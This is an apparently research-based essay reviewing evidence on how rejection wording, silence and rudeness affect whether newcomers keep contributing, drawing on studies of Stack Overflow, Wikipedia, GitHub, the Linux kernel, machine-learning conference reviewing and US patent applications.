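Aaltonen and Wattal's explanation for their result is that giving a reason reduces the newcomer's uncertainty about what will happen next time. In an invented example of how this might work, a forum closes a newcomer's question without saying why. Two explanations seem equally likely to the newcomer. Either the forum doesn't want beginners, so another question is bound to fail, or the question lacked detail, so a fuller one would have an 80% chance of success. The newcomer therefore puts the overall chance at 40%, and leaves if writing another question is only worth the effort when the chance is above 50%.

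A notice that asks for more detail raises the estimate to 80%, and the newcomer stays. A notice explaining that the forum doesn't accept beginners' questions lowers it to zero, and the newcomer leaves with even more reason than before. Giving a reason therefore helps retention only when the truth is more encouraging than the newcomer's own guess. The Stack Overflow notices mostly described faults that people could fix, so they were the kind likely to help retention. Honestly telling someone that their work is far below the standard would also reduce uncertainty, but it would probably reduce retention too.

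If newcomers were using the reason to fix what had gone wrong, we would expect those who came back to do better. Aaltonen and Wattal found no evidence that they did. Piezunka and Dahlander's results also fit this theory poorly. They found that an explanation helped, but how far it engaged with the idea made no difference, while matching the writer's style did. It is hard to see how a similar style could tell anyone what to change in the next idea.

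These findings fit better with the view that a reply matters because of what it shows about the sender. Piezunka and Dahlander think a refusal signals that the organisation wants ideas and is willing to have a relationship with the person. In an article from STVP, Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, Piezunka says that a refusal "leaves people more optimistic about their chances" because it assures them that someone is paying attention. Aaltonen and Wattal's first account, in 2020, was closer to this view. They argued that the new notices worked by making the rejection seem more legitimate, and only later made uncertainty their main explanation.

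The two accounts overlap, since someone who learns that real people read their submission also has reason to expect a fair hearing next time. The uncertainty account is also consistent with the lack of improvement. A newcomer who finds out that the problem was one badly worded question, and not a judgement on beginners, may return with a question of the same quality. The difference between the accounts still matters for anyone writing rejections. If people mainly need to know that someone read their work, a short, sincere note would provide most of the benefit, and a detailed critique would add little to retention. Neither study found that a detailed critique improved the quality of later work.

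Telling people what an organisation wants can also narrow the range of ideas they propose. ESMT Berlin (2024) reports a later analysis by Dahlander, Piezunka and Sanghyun Park of 1.44 million ideas for improving websites. The organisations showed everyone which ideas they had chosen. Where the choices were consistent, contributors gradually proposed more ideas like the chosen ones, which made their ideas more likely to succeed but less varied. Clear reasons for rejection might have the same effect, which would be a loss in a research field that is still working out which approaches are promising.

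### When the kind reason is untrue

In their slides, Bapna and colleagues advise emphasising match quality when rejecting people, but their paper recommends this only "when possible and appropriate". The caveat matters because a message about fit can be false. The trial assigned the reasons by lottery, so the company told some people that others were closer matches when the real problem was that they lacked a qualification. So accurate information about why they had been rejected can't be what made women reapply.

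This hardly matters to the employer if the applicant comes back and gets a job. Bapna and colleagues' trial was too small to track whether the extra applications led to anything. It also couldn't show whether a rejection changed how people applied to other employers. If an applicant lacks a skill that every similar job demands, a false "fit" message encourages another application that will fail for the same reason. That does little damage when applying takes ten minutes on a phone, but when it takes a week to write a research proposal, a candid "better qualified" message might be more considerate, even if fewer people return.

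In the longer run, there is also a risk that applicants learn an organisation tells everyone they were a poor fit. They can then learn nothing from the phrase, even when it is true of them. Something similar happened at Stack Overflow with "not constructive", a polite label that users came to hear as an insult. The site replaced it with a plainer statement about the question and a way to fix it.

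Sometimes poor fit is the true reason for a rejection. A mentor who works on one narrow topic may turn down a strong applicant who wants to work on another, and it would be odd not to say so. When fit isn't the reason, selectors can still say something true that doesn't belittle the applicant, such as how many people applied for how many places. Bapna and colleagues mention a message that praises the applicant and points out how selective the process was, but they didn't test it. They also cite an analysis of employers' rejection letters from 1988, in which 38% mentioned the quality of the other applicants, 19% mentioned the rejected applicant's quality, and about a third gave some version of poor fit.

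### Why so many people hear nothing

Silence is common even if a bare refusal is better, and the usual explanation is the number of applicants. Spending five minutes on each of 10,000 rejections would take 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks. Wattal told The Philadelphia Inquirer that companies with tens of thousands of applicants probably don't care about many of them, and called that view short-sighted.

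But volume only explains why rejections come without reasons, not why some people get no reply, because sending the same short refusal to 10,000 people takes about as long as sending it to ten. Volume also can't explain most of the silence in Piezunka and Dahlander's data, where there were about 19 contributors for every organisation. With an average that low, at most about a fifth of the organisations can have heard from 100 people or more. Most of them could have answered everybody in an afternoon, and presumably either forgot or didn't think it worth doing.

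Communities that really are swamped tend to produce form letters. Wikipedia's volunteers did this when the encyclopaedia was growing exponentially and they had to fend off spam, vandalism and well-meaning mistakes. Editors sent pre-written warnings to newcomers whose changes they had undone. Geiger, Halfaker and colleagues (2021) suspected that these warnings were driving newcomers away, and *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?* reports their experiment with different versions. Messages in which an editor identified themselves and took direct responsibility for the rejection were much more successful than the standard impersonal, passive-voice ones. Editors can still send such a message with one click, so the change takes almost no extra effort. It tells newcomers who rejected their work rather than teaching them more, which fits the idea that a refusal works partly by showing that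 there is a person behind it.

At the other extreme, some open-source projects explain their decisions at great length. Anyone can propose a change to the programming language Go, and its maintainers discuss each proposal in public before deciding. *An empirical study on declined proposals* (Kondo, Alfadel and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,095 of these proposals, of which the maintainers had declined 448 and accepted 337. The 785 decided proposals received 17,665 comments, about 22 each. Half of the refusals took more than a month, and a quarter took more than four months.

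Only 66 of the 448 declined proposals (14.7%) were resubmitted, and more than half of the new versions failed too. Resubmission is a poor measure of retention here, so this is weak evidence that long explanations don't help. Kondo and colleagues counted a proposal as resubmitted if a later one cited its number, so the count misses anyone who dropped a declined proposal and sent in a different one. Many of the ideas also deserved to be dropped, and a good explanation can save a newcomer from trying again. In 85 cases the maintainers declined a proposal because it duplicated another or because Go already had a way to do the same thing, and the right response to that is to use what exists.

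Kondo and colleagues suggest using AI to shorten the wait. They had GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, predict which proposals the maintainers would decline. It scored 0.88 out of 1 when it could read the discussion up to the maintainers' first indication of a decision, and 0.67 when it saw only the proposal. Current models would probably do better. An early warning might spare a newcomer months of waiting, but it isn't clear how people would take a refusal from a machine. Wattal said he expected them to react differently, and wasn't sure that anybody had studied it.

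### AI-written contributions

Kondo and colleagues collected their data in September 2023, before AI agents could write and submit whole code changes. An AI tool can now produce a plausible pull request in minutes, but a maintainer who doesn't know the sender still has to read it to find out whether it is any good. If the sender doesn't understand the code well enough to answer questions about it, they won't learn from a careful explanation of what is wrong.

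Some maintainers have responded by no longer judging every submission. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, ended the project's cash rewards for reports of security flaws after a flood of incorrect AI-written reports. The same month the drawing-software project tldraw announced that it would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. The terminal program Ghostty had a narrower rule, accepting AI-assisted pull requests only for issues its maintainers had already approved.

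These rules have different consequences for a newcomer who writes their own code. Automatic closure gives everyone the same rejection before anybody has read the work. Unlike silence, it makes clear that the decision isn't personal, but improving the code won't change the outcome, so a sensible newcomer goes elsewhere. A rule that contributors must start from an approved issue still lets newcomers contribute. It may even help them if it leads them to talk to the maintainers before writing code, since such early contact was associated with higher return rates in Hao and colleagues' data.

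There seems to be no study yet of how many newcomers such rules have turned away. Researchers could use GitHub's public records to compare retention before and after a project adopts a new policy, but they would first have to separate people from automated accounts. An AI agent that sends 50 pull requests a week isn't discouraged when they are refused, so counting it as a newcomer would make retention look healthy in a project that people were leaving.

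## Harsh and rude wording

Stack Overflow made its notices clearer and less insulting on the same day, so we can't use the change to isolate the effect of insults. To do that, researchers would need to give people the same decision for the same reason, politely to some and rudely to others, and hardly anyone has tried this. Many more have counted how often rudeness happens. Those counts matter because even a very damaging insult drives out few newcomers if few receive one.

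### How often reviewers are rude

Silbiger and Stubler (2019), in *Unprofessional peer reviews disproportionately harm underrepresented groups in STEM*, asked scientists whether they had ever received an unprofessional review comment as a first author. Of 1,106 respondents in 46 countries, 642 (58%) said they had. Another team took a random sample of 380 manuscripts from a database of journals' confidential review records, and three researchers read all 1,147 reports. They found unprofessional comments in 13 reports, each on a different manuscript (3.4% of the manuscripts).

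Both figures can be right, because the 58% covers a whole career and the 3.4% covers one submission. If every submission carries a 3.4% risk, the chance of having received at least one unprofessional comment is 29% after 10 submissions and 58% after 25. Scientists who send rejected papers to a second or third journal can reach 25 submissions fairly early in their careers.

Accumulation doesn't explain everything, though. Silbiger and Stubler's participants reported an average of 3.5 unprofessional reviews, which would take about 100 submissions at 3.4% per submission. One likely reason for the mismatch is that people with a bad experience had more motivation to take part. Silbiger and Stubler recruited through social media, mailing lists and emails to colleagues and to organisations that promote diversity in science. Their definition was also broad, covering not only cruelty and attacks on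 the author but also comments that lacked constructive criticism, so a vague but courteous review could count.

The 3.4% figure may be too low for some fields. An earlier count of 1,491 reports in ecology and evolution and in behavioural medicine found unprofessional comments in 12% of them. If a manuscript gets three reports, and each independently has a 12% chance of containing such comments, nearly a third of manuscripts would get at least one unprofessional report. A newcomer's estimated chance of getting a rude review on a first paper therefore depends a good deal on the field and on who decides what counts as rude.

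### Who says it hurt

Silbiger and Stubler found no significant difference between groups in how likely people were to have received an unprofessional review, but the groups differed in how much harm they reported. About 40% of white men said the reviews had not made them doubt their scientific ability at all, compared with 30% of men of colour, 23% of women and non-binary people of colour, and 20% of white women and white non-binary people. About 20% of women and non-binary people of colour said the reviews had greatly delayed their careers, the highest share of any group.

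These are people's own accounts, which nobody checked against publication records. Men may be less willing to admit to doubt. The questions about gender and ethnicity came first, which Silbiger and Stubler acknowledge could have nudged people towards answers that fit a stereotype.

The survey also lacks a comparison group. Anyone who had never received an unprofessional review skipped the remaining questions, so we don't know how much doubt an ordinary, courteous rejection causes in each group. The difference between white men and everyone else might reflect how they take criticism of any kind. Bapna and colleagues' trial gives some reason to think that wording affects women's behaviour more than men's, but none of its messages was openly rude.

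The survey covers newcomers worst. Only scientists who had published could take part, so a student who quit after one cruel review of a first paper was not eligible. Leaving such people out makes the harm look smaller, while recruiting people with a grievance makes it look larger, and there is no way to tell which error is bigger.

Milder differences in tone do seem to depend on who the author is. Sahakyan and AlShebli (2025), in *Disparities in Peer Review Tone and the Role of Reviewer Anonymity*, used language models to classify the first-round reviews of 32,862 papers in Nature Communications and PLOS One. Negative reviews were uncommon, but among early-career authors they went more often to those who were not white, worked outside the West or were not at a top-100 institution. The gaps were modest. Racial and regional gaps in critical language largely disappeared when reviewers signed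 their names, but reviewers chose whether to sign, so those who did may have been gentler anyway. Both journals publish reviews only for papers they accept, so every paper in the study was eventually accepted.

### Rudeness on GitHub

Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, examined 124,757 conversations from 340 projects between January 2024 and January 2025. A small language model labelled each conversation, and two of the researchers checked the 1,874 labels that a second program had flagged as probable mistakes. The researchers classed a conversation as toxic if its language could make a reasonable contributor feel unwelcome, but did not count harsh technical criticism that stayed professional. They found 946 toxic conversations (0.76%). The rate was 1.19% among pull requests that projects had not accepted and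 0.23% among those they had.

A quarrel can cause a refusal as well as result from one, so the fivefold difference doesn't mean that maintainers are rude when they refuse. People with no role in the project wrote 58% of the comments in toxic conversations, so the disappointed contributor may often have been the one who was rude.

The low rate of toxic language limits how much rudeness can explain. Even if every contributor whose refused pull request contained toxic language left because of it, retention among refused contributors would fall by only about 1.2 percentage points. In the three projects that Legay and colleagues studied, the return rate was 7 to 15 points lower for refused contributors than for accepted ones. Unless rudeness was far more common in those projects, it can account for only a small part of that gap.

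That limit applies only to the people in the conversation. GitHub discussions are public, and someone who reads an insult aimed at another newcomer may decide never to send a first change, a loss that pull request records would not show. Rahman and colleagues also chose popular projects that had a code of conduct or had locked at least one conversation, so small, unmoderated projects may be worse.

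Much of the toxicity involved a few people. Sixteen users had each taken part in at least ten toxic conversations, and together they appeared in a quarter of the 946. Fifteen of them were project administrators, who both wrote toxic comments and acted as moderators. *The Landscape of Toxicity* (Sarker, Turzo and Bosu, 2025), a study of 2,828 projects, likewise found that people who had written toxic comments before were significantly more likely to do so again. It also found that gaming projects were seven times as toxic as others, but its most common category of toxicity was profanity, which need not insult anyone.

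Newcomers are much more likely to get no answer than a rude one. *Does the First-Response Matter for Future Contributions?* (Assavakamhaenghan, Wattanakriengkrai and colleagues, 2021) examined 12,003 first pull requests to 20 popular JavaScript projects. Only 71% got a reply, and the replies were mostly neutral in tone. These were preliminary figures for a larger planned study of whether the tone and speed of the first reply predict further contributions. Five years later, Rahman and colleagues still list the effect of toxicity on retention as future work.

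Assavakamhaenghan and colleagues illustrate a negative response with a maintainer's comment that the proposed behaviour "seems undesired" and that the project should keep what it has. The comment is blunt but polite, and it gives a reason. A study that grouped such comments with insults would mostly measure the effects of disagreement by maintainers.

### Refused patches in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is the project best known for harsh refusals. Contributors send proposed changes, called patches, to a public mailing list, where the maintainers discuss them. For *The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon*, Ferreira, Cheng and Adams (2021) read 1,545 emails sent between January 2018 and March 2019 in 262 discussions of refused patches.

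Ferreira and colleagues judged 112 of the emails (7.25%) uncivil, meaning needlessly disrespectful, and 89% purely technical. Discussions with any uncivil emails had 1.96 on average, which implies about 57 such discussions, more than a fifth of the total. That is far above the 1.19% on GitHub, but their definition was wider and included frustration and impatience. One of their examples is a maintainer's complaint about a patch "corrupted by your email client like this", which many contributors would take as a blunt but useful explanation.

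Even people inside the community disagree about what is rude. Ferreira and colleagues showed three kernel emails to developers at a Linux conference. Half of those who rated one of the emails called it civil, 30% called it uncivil and the rest weren't sure. Its recipient was in the room and explained that the sender was a co-worker of 20 years who was not a native English speaker. He also said the message hadn't been clear enough for a newcomer in the same discussion.

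Ferreira and colleagues found that maintainers wrote 86 of the 112 uncivil emails. The developer stopped replying or abandoned the patch in 24 of those 86 cases (28%). In 46, the developer accepted the criticism, continued the discussion civilly or gave a technical explanation, and in 10 the developer was uncivil in return.

Ferreira and colleagues traced only what followed uncivil emails, so we can't compare the 28% with the share of developers who drop a patch after a courteous refusal. Dropping a patch also doesn't mean leaving the kernel project. Developers who carried on politely may have felt they had no choice, since maintainers decide which patches are accepted.

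Ferreira and colleagues cite an earlier study of how open-source projects handle conflict, which found that suggesting a concrete alternative reduced the damage, while encouragement and clearing up misunderstandings did not. If that holds for newcomers too, a gruff maintainer who suggests another approach may do less harm than a kind one who doesn't.

In September 2018 Torvalds took a break from running the project. The Next Web reported that he had apologised, saying his behaviour might have driven some people away from kernel development entirely. According to Linux Journal's *Linus' Behavior and the Kernel Development Community*, he and several other developers approved a new code of conduct at about the same time. The Next Web doubted that it would change much, because the code's enforcement rules were loose.

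Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether the new rules led more newcomers to stay. Ferreira and colleagues sampled emails from before and after the change but did not set out to compare the two periods. The kernel's emails and code history are public, so researchers could compare how many first-time contributors returned in each period. They would struggle to explain any difference, because the new rules, Torvalds's absence and a wave of publicity all came within a few weeks.

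### A contest with rude refusals

*The Dark Side Of Platform-Based Idea Contests?* (Schaarschmidt, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of rudeness, a field experiment with 315 people in a real design contest that lasted several rounds. It compared refusals that explained the decision, refusals that were non-committal and refusals that were rude. The kind of refusal significantly affected how people felt at first, but the emotional differences shrank as the contest went on. It had little effect on what people did.

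This is evidence that rudeness hurts people without driving them away, but the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial effect on behaviour. If the 315 people were split evenly, 105 received each message. Suppose that half of those who get a polite refusal would enter again. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the rude message cut that share to about 31% or lower. It would probably miss an effect of about 12 points, like the one on the NIH near misses.

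Schaarschmidt and colleagues also report two rounds of 113 and 87 people, which would leave only about 38 and 29 per message. With 38 people per message, the rude message would have to cut re-entry from 50% to about 20% or less for the effect to be reliably detected.

If the 87 are what remained of the 113, nearly a quarter dropped out between the rounds, and dropout could make feelings seem to recover. Hypothetically, if 40 people got the rude message, 20 were upset, and 12 of those 20 quit, then 8 of the remaining 28 would be upset. The share would fall from 50% to 29% although nobody had calmed down. This would be a selection effect, and the quitting would itself be a response to rudeness. The stable behaviour is evidence against this explanation, but the groups are too small to rule it out.

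The setting may matter as much as the numbers, because the study concerns contests that firms run for the public, often their own customers, in which most entrants expect to lose. A rude reply about a design may be easier to shrug off than one about a year's research, especially one from someone with influence over the researcher's career.

A student thesis, *Driving continued participation after rejection* (2025), also compares constructive with dismissive refusals in idea contests. It studies how fair the refusal seems and whether people intend to take part again, so it can't show whether they would return.

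### Advice for reviewers before authors see the review

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger trial, which tested whether reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025 could be persuaded to write better reviews. An hour after a reviewer posted a review, a program privately suggested changes to comments that were vague, unprofessional or already answered in the paper. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions. Each review took about a minute to process and cost about 50 cents.

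Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for this advice. Of the reviewers who received it, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of those not selected. Those who revised after getting advice added 80 words on average, but that figure exaggerates the effect because conscientious reviewers are more likely to revise. Across everyone selected for advice, reviews grew by 21 words on average, compared with 7 for the rest.

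Two AI researchers compared the old and new versions of 100 reviews that had been revised by reviewers who followed most of the advice they were given. Without knowing which version was which, the researchers preferred the new one 89% of the time. Authors wrote 6% longer replies when the reviewer had been selected for advice, perhaps because the reviews gave them clearer points to answer. Papers with at least one review selected for advice were accepted 32.3% of the time, compared with 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

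The trial provides better evidence about vague reviews than about rude ones. Thakkar and colleagues sorted the program's 69,836 suggestions into five groups, all about making a criticism or request clearer or more specific. None was about rudeness, presumably because rude remarks were rare. Vagueness is a more common complaint. At a 2023 computational linguistics conference, authors flagged 12.9% of reviews as poor, mainly because the criticism was vague or superficial.

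Thakkar and colleagues didn't check whether authors submitted again, but the study's design would allow it. They randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were selected for advice. Each group includes more than 2,500 unsuccessful papers. Comparing their authors' later submissions across the groups would show whether more specific criticism keeps people in the field. The effect would probably be small, because most reviews hardly changed.

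### Does harshness protect quality?

Torvalds defended his manner before he apologised for it. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) describes how he justified harsh language as a way to communicate clearly about important design decisions. The project's leaders regarded harshness as part of honesty, and therefore as a way to keep bugs out of the kernel. Similar arguments come up in disputes over blunt commenters on LessWrong.

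Honesty about bad code helps keep it out of the Linux kernel, but most of the project's rejections are not harsh. Ferreira and colleagues cite an estimate that the project rejects about two-thirds of the patches it receives, and in their sample, nine out of ten emails about rejected patches had no emotional tone.

The defence is stronger against people who try to remove harshness by softening the criticism. *Beyond the Review* (2025), an opinion piece arguing that editors should intervene in hostile reviews, rewrites one reviewer's remarks politely. The reviewer wrote of "trying to picture a scenario where the authors' claims make sense" and failing. The replacement, "Consider providing a schematic example to clarify the argument," removes the sneer but also the reviewer's doubt that the claims make sense at all. An author who reads it might add a diagram and resubmit the paper with the same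 flaw. "I can't think of a case in which this claim would be true" would be polite and keep the judgement.

Another possible defence is that a reputation for harshness makes people check their work before they send it. Nobody seems to have tested this. It would be hard to test, because the same reputation could also put off careful people who doubt themselves, and submissions that were never sent don't appear in any record. If Silbiger and Stubler's respondents are typical, harshness causes disproportionate self-doubt among women and people of colour, and there is no reason to think that their code or papers are worse.

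## Whether the right people leave

A defender of blunt rejection can accept that it drives newcomers away but argue that most of those who leave would have contributed little. Reviewers have limited time, and someone who gives up after one blunt rejection won't submit a second weak paper for three more people to read. The newcomer may also benefit from learning early that their talents lie elsewhere.

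According to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, reviewers had written 125,048 reviews of 40,458 papers for ICLR 2027 by early November 2026. At three hours a review, that is about 188 years of full-time work for the first round of one conference.

The prospect of rejection also deters some authors from submitting weak work. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this. Authors in the model have a private sense of how good their paper is. They lose something by submitting to an elite journal, such as months to delay, so they submit only if the reward times their chance of success exceeds that loss. If publication is worth five times what they lose by submitting, authors who put their chance below 20% don't submit.

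Bergstrom and Gross don't model the wording of rejections, but it is easy to add. Suppose submitting is a burden of 1 and a harsh rejection hurts just as much. An author with chance *a* of acceptance then expects to gain 5*a* and to lose 1 for submitting plus (1 − *a*) for harshness. The break-even chance rises from 20% to 33%. An author with an 80% chance expects to lose only 0.2 to harshness, so harshness mainly deters people who expect to be rejected.

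Self-screening works only as well as authors can judge their own work. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of people who submitted to NeurIPS in 2021. The median author put the chance of acceptance at about 70%, but the conference accepted about 26% of papers. Authors with one paper accepted and another rejected ranked the rejected one higher about a third of the time. Newcomers have had less practice and probably judge their own work less accurately. Bergstrom and Gross find that journals and their readers benefit from strict self-screening when authors judge their own papers well, and from looser self-screening when reviewers are the better judges. The second case seems more likely for newcomers.

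So the defence holds only if reviewers judge ability accurately and the weaker of the rejected newcomers are the ones who leave. Accurate judgement doesn't guarantee the second condition, because the newcomers most discouraged by rejection may not be the weakest.

### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the results. Beygelzimer and colleagues, who chaired the 2021 conference, ran a larger version without telling the committees.

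| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random picks | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did better than chance, mostly because they agreed on what to reject. If the conference had run its process again, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected, and about one in seven of the rejected papers would have been accepted.

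The 2021 disagreement rate depends on how papers are counted. The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, which Beygelzimer and colleagues count as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%. But many papers were close calls, and the original figure falls to 16.0% if a paper that one committee marked as able to go either way counts as agreement. Still, on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

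Stricter selection made the results more arbitrary. The two committees picked 29 and 25 papers for talks and other special presentations, about 3% of the total, and only three papers were on both lists. MATS made offers to about 6% of its applicants in summer 2026, though a fellowship may be better or worse at selecting people than these committees were at selecting papers.

These experiments are now twelve and five years old, and Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, knew of no others as of October 2026. Huang used ICLR's public scores to simulate a second committee for papers from 2017 to 2025, and estimated the disagreement at 20% to 25%, with no clear trend. The same method gave 21.9% for the 2021 experiment, where the actual figure was 26.6%, so the true rate at ICLR may be higher too.

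Huang used scores recorded after reviewers had discussed the papers. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* estimates that the correlation between two reviewers' initial scores for the same paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027. In simulations based on those initial scores, a paper in the top tenth had a one in eight chance of rejection in 2023 and a one in four chance in 2027. The top tenth are the papers that many independent reviewers would rate highest on average, which aren't quite the same as the best papers. The simulations leave out authors' replies, which may correct some mistakes.

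Reviewers' reasons vary as much as their decisions. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compares the two 2021 committees' criticisms of the same papers. Only about a third of the criticisms even loosely matched any from the other committee. An AI model also checked criticisms of 101 papers against the manuscripts, and it judged 34% of those with a clear verdict to be wrong. Some of these were probably right when made, because the data cover only accepted papers, whose authors could fix the problems before publication. Still, a newcomer who gets a confident list of faults from one committee should know that another would probably have listed different ones.

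Agreement between committees wouldn't prove that they were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if two committees both accepted the papers with the most references, they would agree but choose badly. If reviewers are going to make mistakes, Cortes and Lawrence would prefer inconsistent ones, which don't shut out the same kind of paper every time. That is a fair point, but it assumes that unlucky authors try again.

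Resubmitting seems worthwhile. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) looked at ICLR papers that had been online for more than three months before the deadline, many of which other conferences had presumably rejected. ICLR accepted them at a higher rate than newer papers in each year from 2017 to 2020. Authors may resubmit only their better papers, so a discouraged author who tried again might not do as well. But noisy reviewing does much less harm to people who try again than to people who take the first decision as final.

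### What became of the rejected papers

Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence also searched for the 1,264 papers it had rejected. They found 680, of which 427 had since been published, 15 of them at NeurIPS. Another 177 existed only as preprints and 76 only as files online. They searched by similar title and contact author's name, so the 584 missing papers include some that authors retitled as well as some they dropped. The search also couldn't show whether anyone left the field.

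Among the rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence found, the higher-scoring ones tended to get more citations, with a correlation of 0.22. Among accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

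This gives the defence of blunt rejection some support. A very low score is a better guide than one just below the line, so rejecting very weak work bluntly is less likely to be a mistake. But a correlation of 0.22 means that scores account for only about 5% of the variation in citations. Abandoned papers have no citations to count, and if they were the weakest, the true correlation would be higher.

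The best evidence that discouragement can lead weaker people to leave more often than stronger ones comes from authors who withdraw papers after seeing low scores. In 2025 authors withdrew a quarter of ICLR's reviewed papers. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* estimates that 9% of the withdrawn papers, about 256, belonged in the top quarter and 28% in the top half. If authors had withdrawn papers regardless of quality, those shares would have been 25% and 50%. The estimate assumes that authors acted only on their average score, though they may have known more about their work than the reviewers did. Withdrawing one paper is also a much smaller step than leaving research.

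### Who gives up on a patent

Patents offer a better test of who gives up, because patent offices record every step. Aneja, Reshef and Subramani, in *Attrition and the Gender Innovation Gap*, studied 971,547 US applications filed between 2001 and 2012. The US patent office never refuses an application for good. The applicant can always amend it or appeal, so an application fails only if the applicant abandons it. About 80% of applications were refused at first, yet about 70% eventually became patents.

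After a first refusal, 21.9% of all-female teams and solo women abandoned their patent applications, compared with 13.5% of all-male teams and solo men. The two groups might have submitted different kinds of inventions, which could explain the gap. Aneja and colleagues therefore compared applicants who had strict examiners with those who had lenient ones, since the patent office assigns examiners more or less at random within each technical field.

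With this method, women were 3.3 to 7.3 percentage points less likely than men to continue after a first refusal, depending on how the researchers counted mixed teams. For solo applicants, the gap was 4.5 points. A first refusal also lowered women's chance of eventually getting a patent by 5.9 to 10.4 points more than men's. In a later version of the paper, the gap in continuing was 3.7 to 6.9 points, according to *The power of persistence*, a summary from Washington University in St. Louis.

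Aneja and colleagues estimate that dropping out straight after the first refusal accounts for 55% to 70% of the gender gap in patents granted. They divide the gap in continuing by the gap in patents, for example 4.5 by 7.5 percentage points for people applying alone. But this assumes that every abandoned application would have succeeded. Of the men who got a first refusal, 86.5% carried on and 62.6% ended up with a patent, so about 72% of those who carried on succeeded. If the women who gave up would have succeeded at the same rate, immediate dropout would explain 40% to 50% of the gap, which is still a large share for a single step in the process.

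The quality of the applications doesn't seem to explain the difference. After adjusting for technical field and year, Aneja and colleagues found that examiners initially rejected women's applications only about 0.5 to 1 percentage point more often than men's. They found no consistent difference in the quality or scope of the applications or the granted patents. The result also held when they controlled for the number of claims and inventors, and when they compared applications by the same inventor. They acknowledge that none of these checks can conclusively rule out a difference in quality.

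The study found that two groups whose work looked about equally good left at different rates after a refusal, so something besides quality affected who left. Support seems to have been part of it, since the gap fell by about half when an employer backed the application or a lawyer handled it. The study doesn't compare strong women with weak women, so it can't show whether the better inventors left. It also concerns only borderline applications, because a strict examiner makes no difference to an application that every examiner would refuse.

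The patent office didn't vary its wording, so these figures describe refusal, not bluntness. But if bluntness makes refusal harder to take, it may well affect the same people most. A newcomer to AI safety with no mentor or institution resembles a lone inventor without a lawyer more than an inventor at a large company, though nobody has tested this analogy.

### Good-faith newcomers on Wikipedia

On Wikipedia, an experienced editor can undo a newcomer's change with a revert, which is a blunt rejection. In *Don't Bite the Newbies*, Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl analysed 400,000 revisions to see how reverts affected editors. Editors contributed less after a revert and were more likely to stop, and the effect was worst for newcomers. The editors who carried on did better work afterwards.

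A defender of blunt refusal could reasonably cite both halves of that result. The improvement might mean that people learned from the revert, or that the weaker editors left. But the edit that gets someone reverted is often worse than their usual work, so their next few edits would tend to be better even if the revert taught them nothing and drove nobody away.

A later study by Halfaker, Stuart Geiger and two colleagues examined who the newcomers were. The number of active Wikipedia editors had been falling since 2007, and one explanation was that the site was attracting worse people. According to Governance Across Borders' *Algorithmic bureaucracy as an explanation for Wikipedia's editor decline* (2013), the researchers found that the proportion of desirable newcomers had not changed since 2006, but more of them were having their edits reverted. They also found that tools that helped volunteers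 quickly remove bad edits worsened the effect of rejection on these newcomers.

Wikipedia became stricter with the same kind of people. If it had been rejecting more newcomers because more of them were vandals, the proportion of desirable newcomers should have fallen, and it didn't. That is strong evidence that the site was driving away people who meant well, but weaker evidence that they were capable, since a well-meaning newcomer can still write badly. An encyclopaedia with a shrinking number of volunteers can presumably use people who need some teaching, but a fellowship with a few dozen places may not be able to.

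### A thousand newcomers

An invented example shows when the defence of bluntness would succeed. Of 1,000 newcomers to a field, 200 are strong, meaning that they would go on to do valuable work. The field accepts 100 people, half of them strong, and rejects the other 900, of whom 150 are strong. If blunt wording makes each rejected person 10 percentage points more likely to leave, the field loses an additional 15 strong people and 75 others.

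The extra departures don't raise the share of strong people among the rejected newcomers, even though five others leave for every strong person. Before these departures, 150 of the 900 rejected newcomers were strong, or one in six. Afterwards, 135 of the remaining 810 are strong, which is also one in six. The five-to-one ratio comes from the initial selection, so the selectors could have achieved the same result by choosing 90 of the rejected newcomers at random and asking them not to come back.

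A smaller pool of contributors still saves reviewers time. Suppose each of the 75 others who leave would have submitted one more paper, and each paper needs three reviews of three hours. Their departure saves 675 hours, or 45 hours for each of the 15 strong people lost. Blunt wording is a net benefit if a strong contributor, after subtracting the time spent reviewing their work, is worth less to the field than 45 hours of reviewers' time. A strong researcher is surely worth more than that to most fields.

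The answer changes if strong and weak newcomers react differently.

| Extra departures among strong newcomers | Extra departures among the others | Strong people lost | Others lost | Break-even value of a strong person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 12 points | 6 | 90 | 135 hours |
| 10 points | 10 points | 15 | 75 | 45 hours |
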